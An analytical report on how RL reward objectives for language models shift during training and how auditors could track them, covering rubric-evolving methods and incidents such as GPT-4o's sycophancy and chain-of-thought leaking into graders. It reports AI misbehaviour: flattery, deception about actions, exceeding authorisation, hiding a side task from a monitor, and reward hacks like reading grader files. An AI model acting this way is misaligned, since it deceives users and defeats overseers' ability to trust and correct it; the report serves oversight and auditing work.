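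If developers adjust a grader or repair an environment during a run, they change the objective that the safety case described. In 卜's account, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and developers must have a plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, might invalidate the safety case. An edit to the reward would lead to a pause only if someone recognised that it undermined the safety case. A list of permitted changes, as in an FDA plan, would leave less to individual judgement.

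The guidelines also call for records of agents' activity that nobody can alter afterwards. These would help an auditor reconstruct the rollouts, but to recompute the rewards the auditor also needs the version of the grader that scored each one. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* explains that developers should also be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, for example to generate data or score answers. This recommendation is more useful for tracing the objective. If a checkpoint had graded 30,000 rollouts in another run before anyone discovered that it favoured answers from copies of itself, the developers could identify those rollouts and work out which updates had used the faulty scores.

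After a serious incident, investigators would run experiments to find out how training produced the behaviour, for instance by removing one suspected cause and training again. They could do this only if the old checkpoints, data and objective settings still existed. OpenAI would publish the conclusions after the investigation. By November, the company had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

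### Access for outsiders

A safety case is more convincing if people without a stake in the run can check it. 卜 says auditors must have enough access to verify the argument. But the review bodies that OpenAI named in November were its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies host evaluators from outside organisations, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment. On 23 September, Wallstreetcn reported that OpenAI would let third parties assess safety during a model's training and development.

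Whether these evaluators can follow changes to the objective depends on their access. An evaluator who can only query a checkpoint can study what the model has learned, but can't tell what the code rewarded. If they could also read the grader's code and its version history, they could ask about an edit on the day it happened, while the engineer who made it still remembered why. They would also need to be free to report a disagreement outside the company.

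The European Commission can already demand the technical documentation for a general-purpose AI model and any further information it needs to assess compliance. It can also evaluate the model, with access that may extend to source code. The Commission might be able to use these powers to obtain a reward log if one exists, but it can't recover reward weights that nobody recorded.

In the United States, OpenAI has asked for binding rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities. Later that year, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set capability threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), their proposal leaves open how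 the thresholds would be enforced.

They prefer to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI published its models' progress on this measure, but outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from the company's internal code. Perplexity is also a poor guide to changes in the reward. Two models could predict text equally well even if only one had trained with a penalty for deception.

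### Trade secrecy and cost

Companies have understandable reasons to keep training objectives confidential. Competitors could quickly copy a good set of rubrics that may have taken months to develop. Publishing a grader's exact criteria could also help people build models that satisfy the criteria without doing the work well. At least one large developer, Xiaomi, has nevertheless published its task mix and the formulas for several of its rewards.

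The case for disclosure is strongest when a model gets worse and outsiders want to know why. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a news report that the model was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. OpenAI hoped to train future models from the same base. An investigator would need the objective histories of both models to find out whether a change in the reward contributed to the problem, because test results alone would show only that their behaviour differed.

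Confidential access would address most of the concern about secrecy. The EU Act already requires authorities to protect trade secrets in the documentation they receive. A company could give auditors the full record and publish a shorter log listing the date of each change, the part of the objective affected, the reason and the measured distance from the reference. An entry stating that the weight of a safety term fell by 20 per cent at step 8,000 would reveal little that a competitor could use.

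Expense and delay are reasonable objections to some safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model activity it covers, and that stricter security significantly delayed research. According to InfoCom, OpenAI argues for common standards because a company that accepts such delays alone may fall behind its competitors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. That body could define a shared format for recording objective changes.

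Those figures are for watching models and securing their environments, but measuring an objective change costs far less. Comparing two policies under two graders, with 1,600 answers from each policy, takes 6,400 gradings. Xiaomi's run produces about 25,000 rollouts per step, so the number of gradings is about a quarter of the rollouts in one step. One hundred such comparisons would take about as many gradings as there are rollouts in 26 steps. The larger expense is probably staff time, because someone has to explain each manual change when they make it.

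## From 2022: language-model rewards revised during training

Many recent training runs change the reward automatically, sometimes at every step and separately for every prompt, instead of relying on an engineer who edits it by hand and can write down the reason. These methods grew out of the slower practice of retraining the reward model from time to time.

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers diverge from those it was trained on. Developers can then collect comparisons of current answers, train a new reward model and continue the run with it, as Ziegler and colleagues did. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* described the same cycle in 2022, although most of its comparisons were of answers from models that had not gone through reinforcement learning.

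Retraining a reward model produces few versions of the objective, so developers can save them all, but it is hard to tell from the model's weights how its scoring has changed. Newer methods change a number or a sentence in plain English, which is easy to read, but they may do so thousands of times. One run in *RARE* covers 2,125 prompts, each with its own rubric, and the code can revise a rubric whenever its prompt comes up.

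### Weights that change at every step

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained models to solve mathematics problems with three rewards, each worth 0 or 1. One was for a correct answer, one for a short answer and one for clear reasoning. The total reward is a weighted sum, and the code adjusts the weights at each step:

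Iᵢ = ∇Jᵢ · (∇J₁ + ∇J₂ + ∇J₃)
wᵢ ← wᵢ exp(aIᵢ), after which the code divides each weight by the sum of all three

Here Jᵢ is the average reward for objective i, and ∇Jᵢ is its gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises that reward fastest. The influence Iᵢ measures how much a small step in this direction would raise the three rewards together. The step size a shrinks during the run, which keeps any one weight from completely dominating the others.

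Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are (2, 0) for accuracy, (1, 0) for clarity and (0, 1) for brevity. They add up to (3, 1), so the influences are 6, 3 and 1. If the weights start out equal and a is 0.1, one update changes them to 42.6 per cent for accuracy, 31.6 for clarity and 25.8 for brevity. Accuracy gains most because its gradient is long and points the same way as clarity's.

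The rule is close to a one-step version of the 2018 meta-gradient, with the unweighted sum of the three rewards as its outer objective. That sum implicitly depends on how each reward is scaled. If the clarity reward ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, its gradient would double, and clarity and accuracy would have equal influence. An auditor therefore needs the scale of each reward as well as the history of the weights.

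The argument for changing the weights during training is that fixed weights can miss well-balanced policies. Suppose three policies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on accuracy and brevity. If the weights sum to 1, the balanced policy always totals 0.45, while one of the other two totals at least 0.5, so no fixed weights make the balanced policy the best. Changing the weights doesn't make it optimal at any step, but can take the run through policies that fixed weights would miss, and developers can keep a checkpoint from that part of the run.

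In the main comparison, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a common method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. They averaged results over the best checkpoints, those that no other checkpoint beat on every objective. Changing the reward weights during training gave an accuracy of 0.836, a clarity of 0.980 and an average length of 650 tokens. Three sets of fixed weights gave accuracies of 0.830 to 0.836, clarities of 0.948 to 0.960 and average lengths of 831 to 861 tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and another instruction-tuned model, however, shorter answers were less accurate, and changing the weights helped little.

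The weight on brevity fell quickly from a third to about 0.2, lower than in any of the fixed settings, yet the answers came out shorter. Lu and colleagues found that models learn brevity quickly, so it may not need much weight for long. Auditors therefore can't infer from a falling weight in a log that the behaviour it rewards is declining. The method also required removing the KL penalty from the objective and loosening the clipping bounds so far that they had practically no effect.

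A simpler variant in the same paper keeps the developers' weights and multiplies the whole reward by a number between 0.5 and 2. The multiplier rises when the latest checkpoint achieves a combination of scores that no earlier checkpoint matched. Standard GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so a multiplier common to the whole group cancels out almost exactly. The logged multiplier could therefore quadruple while the training signal stayed almost the same.

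### A network that sets the weights

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, let a small network choose the weights for each prompt. It might give humour a high weight for a joke request and harmlessness a high weight for a medical question. The reward models stay fixed. At each iteration, the policy receives the chosen weights as an extra input and writes answers, which the reward models score. The code then uses ordinary fine-tuning on the highest-scoring answers instead of a policy-gradient update.

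The code then freezes the policy and trains the weight network on two goals. One is to choose weights that make the selected answers more probable under the current policy. The other is to stay close to reference weights computed from the scores, with a setting τ that controls how strongly they favour the highest score:

reference weight for objective k = exp(rₖ/τ) / Σ exp(rⱼ/τ), summed over all objectives j

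If an answer scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and τ is 1, the reference weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The larger weight goes to the objective on which the answer already scores higher, although the reward models' scales may differ. Xu and colleagues describe the other goal as favouring preferences that are easy for the current policy to use. Both goals base the weights on what the policy can already do, whereas the dynamic reward weighting rule favours objectives that still have large gradients.

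*Meta-Aligner* calls its method bilevel because one level trains the policy and the other trains the weights. Unlike the agents of 2018, the method doesn't differentiate through the policy's update. An auditor needs the prompts and a copy of the network from a given iteration to reconstruct the weights at that point, because there is no single set of weights to log.

### How DR Tulu adds and removes criteria

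Changing a criterion can alter the objective more than changing a weight, because a new criterion can introduce a standard that nobody had in mind when the run began. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, developed a method of this kind, first released in November 2025, for a model that searches the web and scientific papers and writes long answers with citations. Each training question has its own rubric:

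1. Before training, the code searches for material on the question, and GPT-4.1 uses it to write persistent criteria, which stay in force for the whole run.
2. At each step, the policy writes several answers.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, the searches behind them and the existing criteria. It then writes up to five new criteria that separate the better answers from the worse ones. Positive criteria reward strengths, and negative ones penalise faults.
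4. GPT-4.1-mini gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion, including the new ones, and the code updates the policy.
5. The code deletes any non-persistent criterion on which all the answers scored the same. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps a limited number from the top.

An answer's reward is its weighted points divided by the sum of the positive weights, which can change from step to step. An answer that meets three of four criteria with equal positive weights scores 0.75. If GPT-4.1 adds two more with the same weight and the answer meets neither, its score falls to 0.5.

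To demonstrate the method, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation (a technique that lets a model look up documents before it answers). Some answers unexpectedly contained Python code, a known quirk of the Qwen models used for training. GPT-4.1 wrote negative criteria to penalise the code, and such answers became rarer than in a run with a fixed rubric. The new criteria can also close loopholes. For example, a negative criterion can penalise a policy for copying retrieved text word for word, which can make its citations look more accurate.

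Besides the evolving criteria, the objective in the main run included a separate reward for citations, which the team switched off after the first 650 steps. The team branched a run to compare training with and without this reward, and the results were similar. An account of the run that covered only the rubrics would omit this change.

### RARE and the constant scale

*RARE* has a narrower rule for changing criteria, tested mainly on video scripts. The policy writes eight scripts for each request. If all eight get full marks on a criterion, it no longer affects their ranking, and GPT-5.4 may replace it with one based on the remaining differences between the scripts. GPT-5.4 can replace up to three criteria at a time. Qwen3.7-Plus then scores the same eight scripts on the new criteria before the policy is updated. All other criteria keep their wording and scores.

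In one case, all eight scripts included the elements the user had requested, so GPT-5.4 replaced the criterion that checked for them with one that checked whether the story explained its events. A script whose ending accounted for the earlier clues kept full marks. Another got zero because it revealed that its ghost was a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

Each replacement takes over the old criterion's identifier and maximum score, and the number of criteria stays the same. The reward therefore always runs from 0 to 1, and no criterion gains importance merely because its replacement has a different maximum. This helps keep training stable, but it also makes changes in the objective hard to see in a log. Suppose a rubric has three criteria worth one point each, and the code replaces two of them during a long run:

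| Identifier | Criterion at step 100 | Criterion at step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Includes every character the user requested | Leaves no strange event unexplained |
| 2 | Gives each character a distinct voice | Has no scene that repeats an earlier one |
| 3 | Resolves the main conflict | Resolves the main conflict |

At step 100, a script with the right characters and distinct voices but no resolution scores 2/3. At step 400, another script explains every strange event and avoids repetition but leaves the conflict unresolved, and it also scores 2/3. A log that contains only identifiers and points shows 1, 1 and 0 for both, even though the earlier script might score 0 under the later rubric and the later one might omit a requested character without losing a point.

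The average reward can mislead in the same way. In the runs that replaced criteria with checks for flaws, scripts that had all scored full marks on the old criteria averaged 0.82 of the maximum on the new ones. In a rubric with three equal criteria, one such replacement would lower the average reward by 0.06 even though the scripts had not changed. The average would recover as the policy learned to meet the new criterion, so a fairly flat curve could hide much of the learning. Rescoring scripts from both steps with both rubrics would reveal that learning, if the developers had saved the old wording.

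### Training the model that writes the criteria

DR Tulu and RARE each use an outside model to write criteria, and its weights don't change during the run. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric writer along with the policy. The two share a base model, but each has its own small set of additional weights. At every step, the policy writes several answers to a medical question, the rubric writer produces several rubrics, and a fixed judge scores every answer with every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics.

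The rubric writer's own reward has four equally weighted parts:

- how widely the rubric spreads the answers' scores
- how much its criteria differ from one another
- how closely it resembles a fixed, previously written "golden" rubric
- how much the policy's answers improve, by the golden rubric, when it revises them using the new one

Suppose two answers score 0.2 and 0.8 under one rubric, and both score 0.5 under another. The standard deviations are 0.3 and 0, so the first rubric earns more for spread. It is not necessarily better, since it could be separating the answers by something irrelevant. The two parts that use the golden rubric are meant to guard against this. The code updates both sets of weights before the next step, so the objective can change even for a prompt that has not come up yet.

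*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* presents a method called RACE, which also decides when to train the policy and when to train the rubric writer. A single model alternates between writing answers and writing rubrics, while a small judge stays frozen. When the scores of the answers to a prompt differ enough, the code uses them to train the policy. When both the scores and the answers are nearly the same, it skips the prompt. When the answers differ but their scores are nearly the same, it treats the rubric as faulty and stores the best- and worst-scored answers for later.

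When high, nearly uniform scores become common enough, the code stops training the policy and trains the rubric writer on the stored pairs. It resumes training the policy when the rubrics stop improving. The thresholds for these switches also adapt, to keep policy phases near 25 steps and rubric phases near 12. Policy phases averaged 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second. Measurements taken during the run therefore determine which prompts count at a given step and when the criteria change, and an auditor can't infer either from the final thresholds.

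During a rubric phase, a new rubric earns

reward = new gap / max(|old gap|, 0.05), limited to the range from −1 to 1

where each gap is the score of the stored better answer minus that of the worse one. If the old gap was 0.10 and the new rubric gives 0.08, the reward is 0.8. If the new rubric reverses the order and gives −0.08, the reward is −0.8. This rule can turn an accident into a standard. When all the old scores were equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which answer counts as better, and the rubric writer then earns reward for preferring that answer.

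### How the methods compare with fixed rubrics

Each of the four papers reports that its method beat fixed rubrics:

| Source | Measure | Fixed rubrics | Changing rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Average of three research benchmarks | Baseline | Up to 2 points higher |
| Ding and colleagues, 4-billion-parameter model | Per cent of available points on hard medical questions | 27.75 | 36.64 |
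| Ding and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | Same | 38.33 | 42.27 |
| *RARE* | Quality of video scripts, out of 100 | 71.98 | 75.80 |
| *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* | Average of eight general benchmarks | 70.1 to 71.1 | 73.0 |

*RARE* has the most thorough evidence. Its figures average four training runs, and the twelve evaluation criteria never changed. GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacement criteria and did the evaluation, so its biases could have inflated the gain. But when five computer science students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing their origin, most of them preferred the changing rubric's script in 38 pairs and the fixed rubric's in 13.

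Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once and used the same judge for training and evaluation, which makes their larger gains less certain. They also found that a rubric writer with frozen weights produced better results than the golden rubrics, so part of the improvement came from using rubrics written by the same base model, not from training the rubric writer. For DR Tulu, the initial criteria mattered about as much as later changes. After 500 steps with fixed criteria, the average score was 54.8 with a general rubric and 56.7 with criteria based on a web search.

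Changing the criteria during training does not always improve results. *RARE* adapted DR Tulu's method to video scripts, where it scored 70.37, below the fixed rubrics. In the *EvoRubrics* experiments, an earlier method called OnlineRubrics scored 8.04 with the smaller model, against 27.75 for fixed rubrics. In the RACE comparison, another method, which trains the policy and rubric writer together, averaged 68.6, also below every fixed rubric. Each paper reports gains for its own method and losses for at least one competitor, which may be partly because its own method was tuned more carefully.

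### The case for moving criteria, and the risk

The designers' main argument is that the policy stops learning from a fixed rubric once every answer satisfies it. The same can happen with rubrics that change, if they change at the wrong time. When the RACE team alternated between policy and rubric training on a fixed schedule, 27 to 32 per cent of prompts produced identical scores for all answers up to step 800, and 44 per cent did so at step 1,000. The policy learns nothing from such prompts. A fixed rubric also can't cover every fault in advance, as the Python code in DR Tulu's answers showed.

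The standards may come to follow the policy's habits. All four methods look for differences between the current policy's answers, so they can miss a fault that all the answers share. If every answer cited only American studies, a model asked what separates good answers from bad ones would have little reason to mention it. The methods also differ in how they treat a criterion that every answer fails. *RARE* keeps it, because it may describe something the policy still has to learn. DR Tulu deletes it unless it is persistent, because identical low scores have no spread.

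The policy can therefore influence these learning processes, in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, even without planning to, as happened with the word "AI" in Hahm and colleagues' experiment. If the better answers to a prompt happen to use headings, the rubric writer might add a criterion for clear headings, which would stay in the rubric as long as some answers lacked them. Each such criterion could look reasonable to a reviewer.

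Ding and colleagues observed something like this drift when they removed the golden rubric from training. The policy still did well on hard medical questions, earning 34.00 per cent of the available points. But the rubric writer's accuracy at identifying the preferred answer rose from 28.80 to 53.75 per cent in safety comparisons and fell from 54.00 to 45.16 per cent in comparisons about following instructions. They suggest that the criteria had drifted towards the safety concerns common in the medical training data. They also warn that a policy and rubric writer with the same base model may reinforce each other's biases.

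Criteria that never change provide some protection. DR Tulu has persistent criteria and *EvoRubrics* has golden rubrics, while RACE keeps only the judge fixed. *RARE* has no general rule to protect the original criteria once every script meets them. *RARE* therefore checked later checkpoints and found that scripts still largely met the earlier requirements. This result is reassuring for runs that visited each prompt only twice, but a longer run would give the policy more time to abandon a requirement that no longer earned reward.

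### What the developers record and release

*RARE* has the most useful recording rule for an auditor. The code saves each revised rubric before it applies the new scores, and keeps using the old rubric if the revision fails. The team also released its code and documented the model versions, prompts and random seeds. Saving the wording takes little storage, since the 5,273 replacement criteria the team classified would take up less than 3 megabytes at 500 characters each.

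Shao and colleagues released DR Tulu's model, training data, rubrics and code. To recompute the reward at step 2,000, an auditor would need more than the initial and final rubrics. They would need all the criteria that were active at that step, including new ones that the code deleted immediately afterwards. Running GPT-4.1 again on the old answers might produce different criteria, and OpenAI may eventually withdraw the model. Using an open model avoids the risk of withdrawal, but DR Tulu improved somewhat less with one. It gained 4.4 points in 1,000 steps with Qwen3-8B as both rubric writer and judge, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models.

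The *EvoRubrics* code is public, but replaying a run also requires the rubrics sampled at each step or the rubric writer's weights from that step. Replaying a RACE run would require a log of the thresholds, the current phase and what the code did with each prompt. RACE discards its oldest stored answer pairs as new ones arrive, so a copy of the store from the end of the run would lack the pairs that shaped the early rubrics.

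The weights in dynamic reward weighting are easier to preserve, because three numbers per step describe them completely. Lu and colleagues plot these weights over training and have released their code. The plot shows that the weight on brevity fell to about 0.2, but not why it fell at a particular step. To explain a drop, an auditor would need the three influence values from each step, which the code already computes and could save with the weights.

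## 2025 and 2026: unintended changes to the reward, and how they were found

Change logs leave out changes that nobody noticed. In 2025 and 2026, several developers disclosed that their training had rewarded behaviour they did not mean to reward, or had given graders information they were not supposed to have. Their accounts explain which tests missed these faults and suggest what would have caught them sooner.

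### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

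OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.3 more than a flattering one, and two changes each reduce that lead by 0.2. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.1, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1. OpenAI's account gives no weights, so outsiders can't check how much each change contributed.

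The reward changed between model updates, and OpenAI has not shown that it changed within a single run. Each update to GPT-4o involved new post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. An auditor would therefore compare the objective for this update with the previous one, and would need to test the changes together.

OpenAI's automated tests before the launch generally looked good, and so did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. But the A/B test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new signal rewarded. A model that had learned to please raters would therefore do well on both the test and the signal. None of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, discouraged it. The applied objective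 had moved away from the intended objective, which had not changed.

Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over problems with behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

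### Reasoning that reached Anthropic's reward code

In Anthropic's case, the error was in the input to the reward code. Anthropic (2025) confirmed, in an addition to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its stated practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. The concern, as with OpenAI's guidelines, is that a model penalised for mentioning a plan to cheat may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

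In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reasoning affect the reward signal in less than 0.01 per cent of training episodes. These episodes came disproportionately from the later parts of training. In all of them, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a much larger fault: an error in some environments had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected environments covered operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error had affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the 8 per cent figure for all three models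 in its commentary, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The larger fault had therefore already affected Opus 4.6 when Anthropic disclosed the smaller one in that model.

Anthropic does not know how much the exposure changed the models' reasoning, but considers it plausible that their ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets was affected. In one relevant test, a model has to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26 per cent. In the system card, Anthropic suggested that this reticence might come from training on earlier models' reasoning, or from the models' habit of sometimes reasoning in their answers. The larger fault is another possible cause. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to identify the cause, but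 training two branches from one checkpoint, with and without the exposure, could directly test the exposure's effect.

### Why the existing checks missed it

Anthropic already had several checks on its environments. Before releasing Opus 4.6, it gave Opus 4.5 extensive information about how each environment worked, including the full training codebase. It asked the model to score each environment from 0 to 100 for incentives to seek power, and no score exceeded 18. The code may well have contained evidence of the leak, but Anthropic had asked the model to look for something else.

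For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also checked environments before training for mismatches between prompts and rewards, and for reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended. During training, monitors examined the rollouts. When Anthropic tested a key part of this monitoring on realistic reward hacks, that part detected about 90 per cent of them often enough to rate them as severe. But a rollout can look identical whether or not the grader sees the reasoning, so even a perfect monitor of rollouts could miss this fault.

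Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the smaller fault should have led the company to rework its procedures. It suggests that many groups built environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for keeping the chain of thought out of all the graders. It estimates that noticing the larger fault should have taken a few person-hours and that building a fairly reliable check should have taken a couple of person-weeks.

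Redwood describes its account of what happened inside Anthropic as speculation, and the time estimates depend partly on that account. Redwood also acknowledges that protecting readable reasoning was not a top priority, because Anthropic's risk report did not rely heavily on it. Even so, the error affected three models and broke a rule that Anthropic had stated publicly. The kind of documentation the EU requires might not have revealed the error, because Anthropic could have described its intended practice in good faith.

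### A similar case at OpenAI

According to Redwood Research, OpenAI found its own version of this fault when it built an automatic system to detect training on the chain of thought and used it to scan past runs. Some graders had received the chain of thought when they were not supposed to. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the rollouts.

OpenAI concluded that substantial harm was unlikely, for two main reasons. Access to the models' reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how well that reasoning could reveal the models' behaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, though not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on that measure.

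Redwood mostly agreed, and estimated that the evidence removed 80 per cent of the extra concern it would have had about deploying the models. Its main reservation was that an effect on the grader could be too small to detect but still matter over a very large run. OpenAI had compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that did not, but two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree on 3 per cent of rollouts because their prompts differ slightly. With that much background disagreement, the comparison could miss an effect that changes 1 per cent of the scores.

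Redwood also gives a hypothetical example in which the policy mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1 per cent of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowers the score only in those. Since 1.5 per cent of all rollouts are affected, the penalty applies to 15 rollouts in a million (the review's own figure is ten times too high because of a multiplication error). In a run like Xiaomi's, with about 25,000 rollouts per step, 1,000 steps would contain about 375 such penalties. The policy might learn from them to stop mentioning the goal without giving it up.

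OpenAI ran experiments to find out how much training on a model's reasoning it takes to change that reasoning. All but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, but pointed out that rare mentions of bad intentions might respond differently. It estimated perhaps a 3 per cent chance that the training had suppressed such mentions. It also warned against focusing only on this fault, because training on earlier models' outputs, or on final answers alone, may affect the reasoning more.

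### Checking what the grader receives

The most direct check is to save the exact input to the reward function at the moment of scoring and read it. This input is the full prompt for a judging model, after the code has inserted the task, the answer and the rubric, or every field and file the program can open if a program does the scoring. Reading the environment's documentation or template is not enough, because the code may insert the whole transcript where the template specifies only the answer.

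Redwood points out that the people who read these inputs must know to look for chain-of-thought exposure. Otherwise a reviewer could see several paragraphs of reasoning in a grader's prompt and assume they belonged there. A program can do part of the work by searching each grader's input for passages from the saved reasoning, but a simple text search would miss a summary or paraphrase.

The other check is to alter one field and see whether the score changes. Redwood suggests taking random rollouts, changing only the chain of thought, and running the reward function again. If the reward function is a deterministic program, any difference in the score shows that the chain of thought affects the reward. If a model judges the rollouts, the auditor also needs to rescore unchanged ones to measure how much the scores vary between runs.

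The number of altered pairs needed to detect an effect rises quickly as the effect gets smaller. If repeated scores of the same rollout have a standard deviation of 0.1, about 400 pairs give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average shift of 0.02 at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a shift of 0.002 takes about 40,000 pairs. Redwood is concerned about such small shifts because training may contain far more rollouts than the test does. It recommends reporting the average difference in reward as a share of the reward's standard deviation, which would show how much of the training signal came from the reasoning.

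The effect on the score also depends on what the auditor changes. Replacing one ordinary chain of thought with another may leave the score unchanged, while adding the sentence "I will edit the test file so that it passes" may lower it sharply. An auditor should therefore try both random changes and content that a grader might penalise.

A reasonable reply to the criticism of Anthropic is that many of the exposed fields may have had no effect, and these tests are relevant to that claim. If a program only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, it doesn't matter that the program also received the model's reasoning. The three affected sub-domains probably include many tasks that a program can check this way. But Anthropic says the reward code included preference models in some cases, and a model that judges overall quality could easily score a response differently if the reasoning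 admits to cheating. Even a simple program can go wrong if it searches the whole transcript for the correct number, because the policy can then earn the reward by listing many guesses in its reasoning.

An auditor can read the grader's input to see which fields it contains, and alter a field to measure how much it affects the score. The auditor needs both results, because a field that has no effect now could gain one when developers replace the grader or add a criterion.

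### How many samples to inspect

If a fault affects a share p of rollouts, the chance that n random samples all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a fault in 8 per cent of rollouts, 100 samples miss it with probability 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0002. Redwood's suggestion of inspecting 100 random inputs would therefore almost certainly have exposed the larger Anthropic fault, provided that the reader recognised it. At two minutes each, the inspection would take a little over three hours. The same number of samples would probably not have found the smaller fault:

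| Share of rollouts affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 per cent | 99.98 per cent | 36 |
| 1.5 per cent | 78 per cent | 199 |
| 0.01 per cent | 1 per cent | About 30,000 |

The smaller fault affected less than 0.01 per cent of episodes, so even a sample of 30,000 might have missed it. Reading that many by hand would take 1,000 hours, but an automatic search could cover them easily, and Xiaomi's run produced almost that many rollouts in one step. If 100 random inputs contain no fault, the auditor can say only, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 3 per cent of rollouts have it.

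Sampling from each environment is often more efficient than sampling at random from all rollouts, because rollouts in the same environment usually share the same reward code. Suppose a run has 147 environments and one of them supplies 0.01 per cent of the rollouts. If that environment's code always passes the reasoning to the grader, one sample from each environment, or 147 in total, is certain to include the fault. Random sampling would need tens of thousands of rollouts to be likely to include it. If the fault affects only a tenth of the rollouts in that environment, 29 samples from each environment, or 4,263 in total, give a 95 per cent chance of including it.

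This method needs a fresh sample whenever the code changes. It works poorly if an environment has several scoring routines and the auditor samples only the most common one. In Anthropic's smaller case, all the affected episodes involved the same type of request, so the auditor would also have needed to sample by type of task. Most of those episodes came late in training, so a check completed halfway through could have missed many of them. Redwood suggests giving extra attention to the parts of training that most influence the final model.

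An auditor who samples the same number of rollouts from every environment has to weight each environment by its share of training rollouts to estimate the overall rate of a fault. For example, if three of 147 environments have the fault, they make up 2 per cent of environments but could supply 8 per cent of rollouts.

### Avalon-M1's audit rounds

Continuous auditing can find many more kinds of fault. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to work as an organisation of up to nine agents, across 147 environments. They audited the environments before training and kept auditing them throughout the run, examining between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days.

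For each session, the team extracted the result of every tool the agents used, including its text, reward and metadata, together with any errors and the reason the session ended. They then ran four kinds of check:

- They looked for events that should never happen, such as two final results in one session or a reward that was not a finite number.
- They measured how many sessions ended because of technical failures.
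- They searched for signs of cheating, such as attempts to read the grader's files or fetch code from the internet.
- They looked for large clusters of identical scores, and reconstructed the work behind the three best sessions in each environment.

The team confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it. Over the run, they merged 305 fixes into the code of 114 environments. The most common reward hack involved reference material, such as correct answers, rubrics or the names of hidden tests, that 60 environments leaked to the model. Information passed from the grader to the policy, the reverse of the fault at Anthropic. The team also fixed incorrect grading or broken tasks in 34 environments, and in 16 they fixed scoring that gave too much credit for a constant answer.

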